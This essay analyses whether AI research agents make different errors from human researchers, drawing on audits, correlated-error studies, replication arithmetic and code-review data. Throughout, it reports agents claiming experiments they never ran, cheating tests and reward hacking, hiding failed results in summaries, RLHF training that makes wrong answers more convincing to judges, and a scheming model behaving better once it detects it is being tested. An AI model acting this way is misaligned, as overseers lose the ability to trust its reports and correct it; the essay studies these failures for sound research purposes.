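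The audit also doesn't correct for extra tries. ScientistTwo tunes each new idea over several rounds and requires it to beat the published human score. It then picks the best idea by its results on the full benchmark and writes the paper from those same results. The average improvement of 25.2% over the human methods (the median was 7.7%) therefore probably includes some luck.

Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with the human originals. On a scale where 3 means equal, the average ratings were 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of baseline methods and benchmarks, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. These ratings are stronger evidence of quality than the AI scores. They seem to conflict with the rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' study, whose agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, but those agents were given an open question, while ScientistTwo started with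 a published solution, working code and a score to beat.

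## Whether agents' errors differ in kind or only in frequency

If agents make the same mistakes as people, only more or less often, counting errors is enough to compare them, and safeguards such as peer review should work on both. But an agent and a person with the same error rate could still pose different risks if their mistakes differ in kind. The difference could be in the type of mistake, where it turns up, how easily reviewers notice it, or whether many agents make it at once.

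### Types of error

Data leakage is a mistake agents may have learned from people. By 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of leakage had grown to 648 published papers in 30 scientific fields, according to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026). Agents' programs also leak test data. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes a machine learning engineering agent with a separate checker that looks for leakage in each script before it runs.

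Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026), in *SEMPIPES*, report often seeing agents write code that joins the training and test data and then prepares them together, for instance by rescaling both with a shared average. In the bird example, this would mean adjusting the brightness of the training photographs with an average that includes the test photographs, so that a little information about the test reaches the classifier. The pattern is common in code from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. Ovcharenko and colleagues suspect that language models learned it there. They give three examples from each of two systems and did not measure a rate, so this is only a reasonable guess.

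Claims about work that nobody did are harder to compare between humans and agents. Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) pooled surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. About 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data. In *Into the Unknown*, 68 of 135 agent-written papers (50%) claimed finished work that the agent hadn't done.

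The surveys cover a whole career, while the audit covers one paper. If each scientist writes 30 papers and the 2% who admit to fabrication did it once each, the rate is one paper in 1,500. The true rate is probably higher, because some people will not admit to misconduct even anonymously. More importantly, people can't admit to errors they don't know they made, but an auditor with the logs can catch them, such as the four experiments that Claude Fable 5 left out of its launch script and then counted as complete. Deliberate fabrication is surely much rarer among people than one paper in two, but careless claims that work is finished may not be much rarer than that.

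The causes probably differ as well. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, gave four machine learning ideas to a pipeline of agents running on 2025 models, and three of the attempts failed. In one case the agent claimed to have validated its hypothesis, but its error was zero only because a dummy reward signal had made the test meaningless. The agents also lost track of earlier decisions as sessions grew longer. An agent can therefore report ten seeds after running nine because it has lost count. People lose count too, but that would hardly lead them to report an experiment they never ran.

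| Error | Evidence from people | Evidence from agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug or mismatch with the paper | About six discrepancies worth mentioning per NeurIPS 2025 paper with code | Text and code disagreed in 90 of 135 papers | Same type |
| Data leakage | 648 papers in 30 fields | Held-out data used during development in 23 of 135 papers | Same type, perhaps copied from people |
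| Weak baseline method | Unfair comparison in 60 of 76 articles on fluid equations | An agent went on testing with a baseline method 95% below its published level (Trehan and Chopra) | Same type |
| Selected run | Most metric learning papers gave the best test score seen during training | Agents submitted their best run on each dataset in InnovationEval | Same type |
| Overclaiming | 23% to 81% misread null results, depending on the definition | 68% of abstracts with null results misread them | Same type, overlapping rates |
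| Misattributed number | 262 inconsistent results in 49 papers, cause unknown | About 81% of the numbers without a proper source | Unknown, since nobody has traced people's numbers to their logs |
| Work claimed but not done | About 2% of scientists admitted fabricating or falsifying at least once | 68 of 135 papers | Same act, probably more frequent and often with a different cause |
| Invented citation | 0.76% to 0.98% of papers a year had an invalid citation, 2020 to 2024 | 13 to 61 of every 100 runs invented a source, depending on the model | Closest to a new type |

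Most of these errors were common before language models could do research. Invented citations are the closest to a new kind of error, because people who cite carelessly usually garble a real reference instead of making up a paper. They are also among the easiest errors to remove, because a program can look up every reference, as Google's ScientistTwo did successfully.

### Errors that agents share

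Two people who each get a fifth of cases wrong can correct each other if they get different cases wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure of this called error consistency, to compare people with image-recognition programs. It is how much more often two researchers or models are right and wrong on the same cases than their accuracies alone predict:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

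"Agreement" here means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two checkers are each 80% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would be expected to agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Independent errors give a score of 0, and errors on exactly the same cases give a score of 1. When two checkers are equally accurate, the score equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

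Shared errors make a second checker much less useful. Say that two checkers each miss 30% of the errors in a set of papers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the misses correlate at 0.6, both miss

0.09 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21.6%

The second checker then catches only 28% of what the first one let through, instead of 70%.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had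 built them. When some of the models were used to judge the others, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting to everyone, including people. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this using 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. The remaining agreement averaged about 0.14 out of a maximum of 1. This is a different measure from error consistency. The figure is small, but the adjustment also removes mistakes that nearly every model makes, which a second model can't correct. The pairs whose writing was least alike, as measured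 by a file-compression program, scored 0.086, about half as much as the most similar pairs (0.167). Choosing dissimilar models therefore seems to help, though not enough to make their errors independent.

One comparison of forecasts is weak evidence that models' errors are much more correlated than people's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 yes-or-no events. Their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research that Spiro cites. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters share an error whenever an event surprises both of them. If both gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors would correlate perfectly even though neither had made a mistake. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of the events,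 and the human figure may have been calculated differently.

Programming offers a better comparison, because people and agents have done the same task. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The vote works well only if the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each of 27 students from two universities wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently.

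*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents running on 23 models and writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected from independent failures. The expected count for the students' programs was similar, roughly 126, so by this measure the agents' programs were more independent. However, the agents had some advantages. They used several languages, while the students all used Pascal, and the agents' training data may have included discussions of the specification, which has been public for decades.

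Agents fail less independently when they all run on one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When a single model wrote all the programs, voting gave less than 30% of the possible gain.

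People's errors are not independent either, even when they work alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average error consistency of 0.49 between pairs of people on an image-recognition task with ten participants, with a range from 0.15 to 0.81. In *LAION-C* (2025), which used different images, error consistency between people and image-recognition programs ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. If two human checkers' misses correlated at 0.49, about 19% of errors in the earlier example would get past both, close to the 21.6% for a correlation of 0.6.

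Nobody seems to have calculated error consistency for human researchers doing research, but there are signs that it is well above zero. Metric learning papers copied the same poor scores for old methods, and sixteen papers gave AugMix the same wrong title. Researchers also read the same textbooks and start from the same code. But 29 teams given the same data on soccer referees split 20 to 9 in their conclusions.

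The largest difference may be scale. If one model wrote a thousand papers and its errors had a correlation of 0.6 between any two papers, averaging all thousand results would reduce the error no more than averaging about 1.7 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.6). A thousand human researchers share many habits, but their errors are probably less correlated because they are different people.

### Errors that reviewers can't see

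Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' errors will be harder to spot than human ones, mainly because of how companies train the models. Part of the training rewards answers that human judges approve of. When judges notice an error, training makes it less likely to recur, but an error they miss goes unpunished and may even be rewarded. The remaining errors are therefore the ones people tend to miss.

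Made-up numbers show how this could mislead. Suppose a model's papers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 73 in total. If a round of training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 18 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones remain. After a second round, about 4 obvious and 8 subtle errors remain, and reviewers find only about 4 of these 12. The model now makes about a ninth as many errors as it did at first, but reviewers find only a twentieth as many, so they would overestimate the improvement by a factor of more than two.

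Human research goes through a similar filter, since the errors in a published paper are the ones its authors and reviewers missed. Researchers also learn over a career what reviewers object to. The difference is one of degree, because a model gets far more rounds of feedback in training than any person receives.

A more worrying possibility is that training teaches a model to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by training models on signals of human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and giving people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer on questions about long texts, and 18 points more likely on programming problems. This is direct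 evidence that training can have this effect, though the models were much weaker than today's and the judges had little time. ScientistTwo's revisions had a milder version of the same effect, since they raised scores mainly from the AI reviewer they were written to satisfy.

However, many of the errors that agents make now are crude, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many are relatively easy to catch. They report that on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Anyone who ran the code would notice the false claims, and a log would usually reveal the cheating. The meaningless zero that Trehan and Chopra's agent mistook for a success was also visible in the raw results, although the agent's summary report hid it.

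Agents also make subtle errors. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, gave agents the data, code and text of eight papers about recordings from mouse brains and asked them to convert the data into a common format. All 48 runs produced a dataset in the right format, but only 11 datasets passed every check. Two people rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions, and most of the mistakes were choices that looked reasonable, such as which neurons to exclude. In one run, Claude Code averaged the signals over time windows that were too long, which erased much of the brain activity. Its dataset still did better than the expert's version in the analysis it was meant for, so a reviewer who looked only at the score would have preferred the one with the error.

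AI judges also missed many of these mistakes. Without the expert's solution to compare against, a judge running on Claude caught 28% of the mistakes that the first human rater had marked, and one running on Codex caught 56%. The second human rater caught 60%, and was right much more often when flagging a mistake (62% of the time, against 34% for the Claude judge and 28% for the Codex judge). Having one company's model judge the other's work did not help. The two models may miss the same kinds of mistakes, or both may just be poor at the task.

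The same study doesn't show that agents' mistakes are harder to see than people's, because no group of people did the conversions under the same conditions. Zhang and Branson found that newer models made fewer mistakes, with the best set-up averaging 91%, so subtle mistakes were not simply replacing obvious ones while the total stayed the same. A direct test would be to hide known human and agent errors in similar papers and measure what share of each the same reviewers catch.

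Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make what they call alien mistakes, which reviewers miss because no person would make them. Suppose an agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the agent names the file "scheming_test.py", the model under test can infer from the name that it is being tested, and may behave better than usual. A human researcher is unlikely to choose such a name, and a reviewer may not think to look at file names. The problem is easy to check for once someone has thought of it.

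How much a hidden error matters depends on whether later work exposes it. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, a mistaken finding that a system is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone discovers the error. In ordinary machine learning research, other people often use a new method and find out whether it works, though the correction can be slow, as it was with the copied scores in metric learning.

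### Errors in unexpected places

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people's mistakes are fairly predictable. They tend to occur at the edges of what someone knows, come in clusters, and become more common when the person is tired. Someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects, so a model might get a calculus problem right and then claim that cabbages eat goats. They add that a model is just as confident when it is wrong.

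Where the errors fall matters because reviewers don't have time to check everything. Suppose a paper makes 100 claims and five are wrong. If four of the five are among the 20 hardest claims, a reviewer who checks those 20 will find four errors. If the errors are spread evenly, the reviewer will find an average of one error by checking 20 claims and four by checking 80.

Agents' mistakes in research seem to be less random than Schneier and Sanders describe. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a small number of bugs caused most of the failures, and many came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The students' shared failures in 1986 had also come from a few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry. Zhang and Branson could sort most of the agents' mistakes into five groups, such as filtering the data wrongly or guessing what a variable meant from its name. A reviewer who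 knows these groups can check for them first. Schneier and Sanders were writing in January 2025 about models much weaker than current ones. They also list some mistakes that models and people share, such as giving different answers when someone rewords a question.

It is still hard to predict which run will go wrong. Zhang and Branson ran each agent three times on every dataset. On more than 20% of the subtasks, the grade differed between runs of the same agent, and on about 5%, one run matched the expert's solution while another was plainly wrong. People are inconsistent too, but the study does not report how often an expert who repeated the work would make a different mistake.

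The confidence agents express is also a poor guide to where they have gone wrong. Sometimes they sound too sure, but they can also hedge too much, as in a paper David Africa complained about. When a paper hedges every claim, readers can't tell which ones are doubtful, just as they can't when it hedges none. Agents' logs can be more informative. Fei and colleagues found that agents often notice a serious problem in their own work but leave the conclusion unchanged, so a reviewer who read the log would often know where to look.

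Repeating a task can expose errors that vary between runs. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which few people would tolerate. In research, one could have an agent repeat an analysis from scratch and then inspect the places where the results differ. This would catch mistakes like those that changed between Zhang and Branson's runs, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. The small gain from voting among one model's programs suggests that there are many of those.

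## Whether human error rates are a good enough standard

Agents make mostly the same mistakes as people, so someone who expects them to automate AI research could answer complaints about their errors like this:

1. Human machine learning research is full of errors.
2. The field advanced quickly anyway.
3. Agents make similar errors, and not much more often.
4. So errors will not stop agents from automating AI research.

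There is strong evidence that errors are common in human research, with roughly five to ten visible mistakes in a typical paper. Whether agents do about as well depends on the agent. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly 98% of the integrity questions in *Into the Unknown*, while six of the nine agents failed the integrity check on every paper.

Machine learning has advanced despite researchers' errors, but this progress supports using human error rates as the standard for agents only if those errors did little harm. If they did little harm because something kept removing them, agents' errors will be harmless only if the same thing removes those too.

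### People on both sides

Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who expects fast progress, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that AI capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, that AI's own research probably explains most of the acceleration, and that there are no clear bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, less than a year away. If this is right, agents' errors have not been serious enough to prevent the speed-up, whatever their rate.

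The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check how a different interpretation would change the estimate.

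Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take RSI seriously, but they object to the evidence for it. Most tests of progress towards RSI use tasks where success is easy to verify, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* describes a "growing chasm" between agents' performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. Its main example is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, in which experts rejected both of the agents' papers. This objection is more to the conclusion than to any of the premises, because an agent could make no more false claims than a person and still fail to automate research if it chooses poor questions or gives up on good ideas.

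### How errors dilute true findings

Whether a field can live with its errors depends on how many of its reported successes are real. Suppose a share π of the ideas that researchers test actually work. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an idea that works, and the false-positive rate, α, is the probability that it reports a success for an idea that doesn't. The share of reported successes that are real is then

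π × power ÷ (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, with a statistical power of 0.8, so they detect 80 of the working ideas. If their false-positive rate is 5%, they also report success for 45 of the 900 ideas that don't work, and 80 of their 125 reported successes (64%) are real. If the rate is 25%, they report success for 225 ideas that don't work, and only 80 of 305 reported successes (26%) are real.

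Bugs, leaked test data and unequal tuning all raise the false-positive rate, whoever is responsible for them. The rough estimate from McGreivy and Hakim's articles on fluid equations was that 55% of the claimed wins were false. If 10% of ideas work and the power is 0.8, a false-positive rate of about 11% would produce that result. Human machine learning research may therefore have had a false-positive rate well above the textbook 5%.

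"Not much more often" can still mean a large difference in results. Useless ideas outnumber working ones nine to one in this example, so doubling the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% cuts the share of successes that are real from 64% to 47%. Halving the power to 0.4 has the same effect. This matters for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, which dropped promising hypotheses after small tests. Dropping a good idea isn't a false claim, and no integrity check would count it, but it lowers the share of successes that are real.

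Agents could also produce less reliable results than people at the same error rate, because they make it easy to run many more experiments. A person with time for ten experiments picks the ten most promising ideas, but someone with a thousand agents may test ideas that nobody would otherwise have tried. If only 2% of those ideas work and the false-positive rate is 5%, about 25% of the reported successes are real.

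Running more experiments might still be worthwhile. Testing 10,000 such ideas would give 160 real successes, twice as many as the 80 from the 1,000 better ideas. But they would be mixed with 490 false ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

### What removed people's errors

Repeating experiments is one way to separate real successes from false ones. If an independent team repeats the experiments behind the 305 successes reported at the 25% rate, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, it confirms 64 of the 80 real successes and about 11 of the 225 false ones. About 85% of the confirmed successes are then real, but the team misses 16 ideas that work.

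This depends on the second team not repeating the original mistakes. At a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would have produced 45 false successes, so suppose the other 180 come from mistakes such as leaked data. If the second team reuses the script that leaked data, all 180 pass again, and the share of successes that are real stays at 26%.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the history of science as a large-scale sorting of ideas. In the 19th century, most physicists believed without good evidence that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because others kept building on ideas and finding out which ones failed. Bowkis and colleagues say that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology.

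Later use exposes some errors in machine learning research but misses others. People will notice the faults in a widely used training method, and the gains on ImageNet held up on new photographs. But the low scores that papers copied for old metric learning methods went uncorrected for years. The field's progress is therefore evidence that later use removes many errors, but it doesn't show that the errors were harmless.

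In work with a measurable goal, a hidden test can substitute for later use and give a result in days. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves the code controlling a research agent. One agent proposes a rewrite of that code, and the rewritten agent attempts a set of AI engineering tasks on a fixed budget. The rewritten agent sees one score while it works, but the system grades its final answers on data it never saw. The system keeps the rewrite only if that hidden grade beats the best so far.

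In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that people at the company, Weco AI, had developed over two years. Keeping the highest of many noisy grades selects partly for luck, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the results on four outside benchmarks. The final version matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. But it beat a version from about halfway through the run on only two of them, so some of the later improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

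The hidden test also seems to have reduced cheating. On a separate set of tasks, the starting agent engaged in reward hacking (raising the visible score without achieving the intended goal) 55% of the time. The rate fell to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. A filter that needs no human reader can apparently remove some errors, but not all of them.

This kind of filter needs a number that captures the goal. The tasks that Kapoor and colleagues call verifiable have one, but open-ended tasks don't, so the chasm they describe between the two may partly reflect whether an automatic filter is available. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar distinction between research to make AI more capable, where benchmarks quickly measure the result, and alignment research, where no such measure exists.

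Rival groups also catch fewer of each other's mistakes when their agents all run on the same few models, since those models share errors. There is also less time to notice a problem. In AIDE², each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, so later rounds build on any mistake that passes the hidden test. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar if agents invent the measures that other agents optimise, because a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that optimises it.

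### More papers than people can check

People can only check so many results. If checking a result takes a researcher a quarter as long as producing it, a fixed staff that used to do both could release at most five times as many checked results as before, even if agents produced results instantly. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that reviewers who hurry to keep up with more papers will miss more errors.

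Economists have already run into this problem. Between January and April 2026, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, but could not afford to have experts review them all. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well language models could do the checking instead. They listed the types of error such papers can contain and tested 80 combinations of model and settings on papers with a known error.

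The best of the first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models caught roughly five in six, and in July Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol caught 99%. The lowest price at which a checker caught half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall fell when a paper contained two. Published machine learning papers seem to average more than five mistakes each, so 99% probably overstates recall in ordinary use. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, so the false-alarm rate that goes with 99% recall is unknown. The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

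Even an excellent checker removes only some false findings. Suppose a checker reviews the same 305 reported successes, never flags sound work, and can detect false findings caused by mistakes but not those caused by chance.

| Filter applied to the 305 reported successes | Real ones left | False ones left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 225 | 26% |
| Checker that catches 60% of mistakes | 80 | 117 | 41% |
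| Checker that catches 99% of mistakes | 80 | 47 | 63% |
| Replication that repeats half of the mistakes | 64 | 97 | 40% |
| Independent replication | 64 | 11 | 85% |
| 99% checker, then independent replication | 64 | 2 | 96% |

A nearly perfect checker brings a sloppy field back to about the 64% of a careful one. Raising that figure further takes new experiments, because a lucky result contains no mistake for a checker to find. These are expensive. SAI's full reproductions of ICML papers had a median cost of about $8,900, while ScientistTwo spent about $3,800 on average to produce a paper. The two projects covered different papers, but the comparison suggests that replication may not keep pace with writing even if agents do both.

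Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing what people have to read by having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to carry the same information. People would check those studies instead. Each replacement would be judged by whether another agent could predict the original conclusions from it. This would measure how much information survives, but if the original conclusions were wrong, a faithful replacement would be wrong too.

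### Evidence from companies

Software companies have been through a similar increase in volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Developers proposed an average of 21.2 code changes each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes.

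The quality measures barely moved. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best field evidence for the claim that agents' errors in code are not much more frequent than people's.

The share of changes that a company undoes is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because human review became thinner as automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. A company can undo only the bad changes that someone notices. If 2% of changes were bad and people noticed 80% of them, the company would undo 1.6% of all changes. It would undo the same 1.6% if 3.2% were bad and people noticed half of them.

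The evidence on code quality is mixed. The share of proposed changes that developers never merged into the main code rose from 9% to 15%, although AI-written changes were merged as often as others by the same author in the same month. Review became thinner for all code, but people were as likely to review an AI-written change as a comparable human one, and commented on it slightly more. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say their measures would miss defects that take longer to appear and code that is hard to maintain.

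Review is becoming less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged code changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024 for both kinds of change.

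AI reviewers may not relieve the pressure much. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code.

AI laboratories report more on speed than on errors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research process as a whole, though some components were automated with people still involved. The news site Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. That figure is not an error rate, since steering includes deciding what to build, but it shows that Google was still applying human judgment to most of its agents' work.

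In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI systems that assist scientists, which is compatible with people steering most changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures output by lines of code changed, experiments and a capability index. The first two would go up whether the additional work was right or wrong. A rising capability index is better evidence that agents' errors are tolerable, but only with the human checks the company still has in place.

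### Which people to compare with

How agents compare with humans depends on whether the human standard is the average published paper, a first draft, or the work of the best researchers at a leading laboratory.

By the standard of the average published paper, the best agents do about as well as people on narrow problems. Human reviewers rated ScientistTwo's papers equal overall to the accepted papers it started from. Most agents in *Into the Unknown* would probably fall short of that standard, though nobody has put human papers through the same integrity check. The standard suits a reader deciding how far to trust a new paper, because the reader would otherwise rely on published papers.

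Human first drafts are an easier standard than published papers, and a fairer one for an agent whose work has had no outside review. Agents would look better by this standard, but we don't know how much better, because researchers rarely release their drafts with the code and logs. ScientistTwo's audit shows how much revision can matter, because about a fifth of the system's drafts described a method that didn't match their code until other agents repaired them. Comparing the unrepaired drafts with published papers would understate the system's reliability, and comparing the repaired ones with human first drafts would overstate it.

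Claims about automating AI research should be judged against the best staff of a leading laboratory, since agents would have to replace them. How well agents compare depends on the task. On work with a measurable score, Weco AI's system outperformed an agent that the company's own engineers had spent two years on. On Epoch AI's broader tasks and the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, agents fell well short of what experts would accept.

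Error rates may also be the wrong measure for top researchers, who probably differ from others mainly in which ideas they choose to test. If 30% of their ideas work, compared with 10% of other researchers' ideas, then 1,000 experiments with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5% would give them 240 real successes instead of 80, and 87% of their reported successes would be real instead of 64%. An agent that matched their power and false-positive rate but tested ordinary ideas would make a third as many discoveries.

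Even the best human error rate may be too high for judging whether an AI system is safe to release. Mistakes in other fields were tolerable because later work exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten papers have at least a 5% chance of failing together, however carefully their human or AI authors checked each one.
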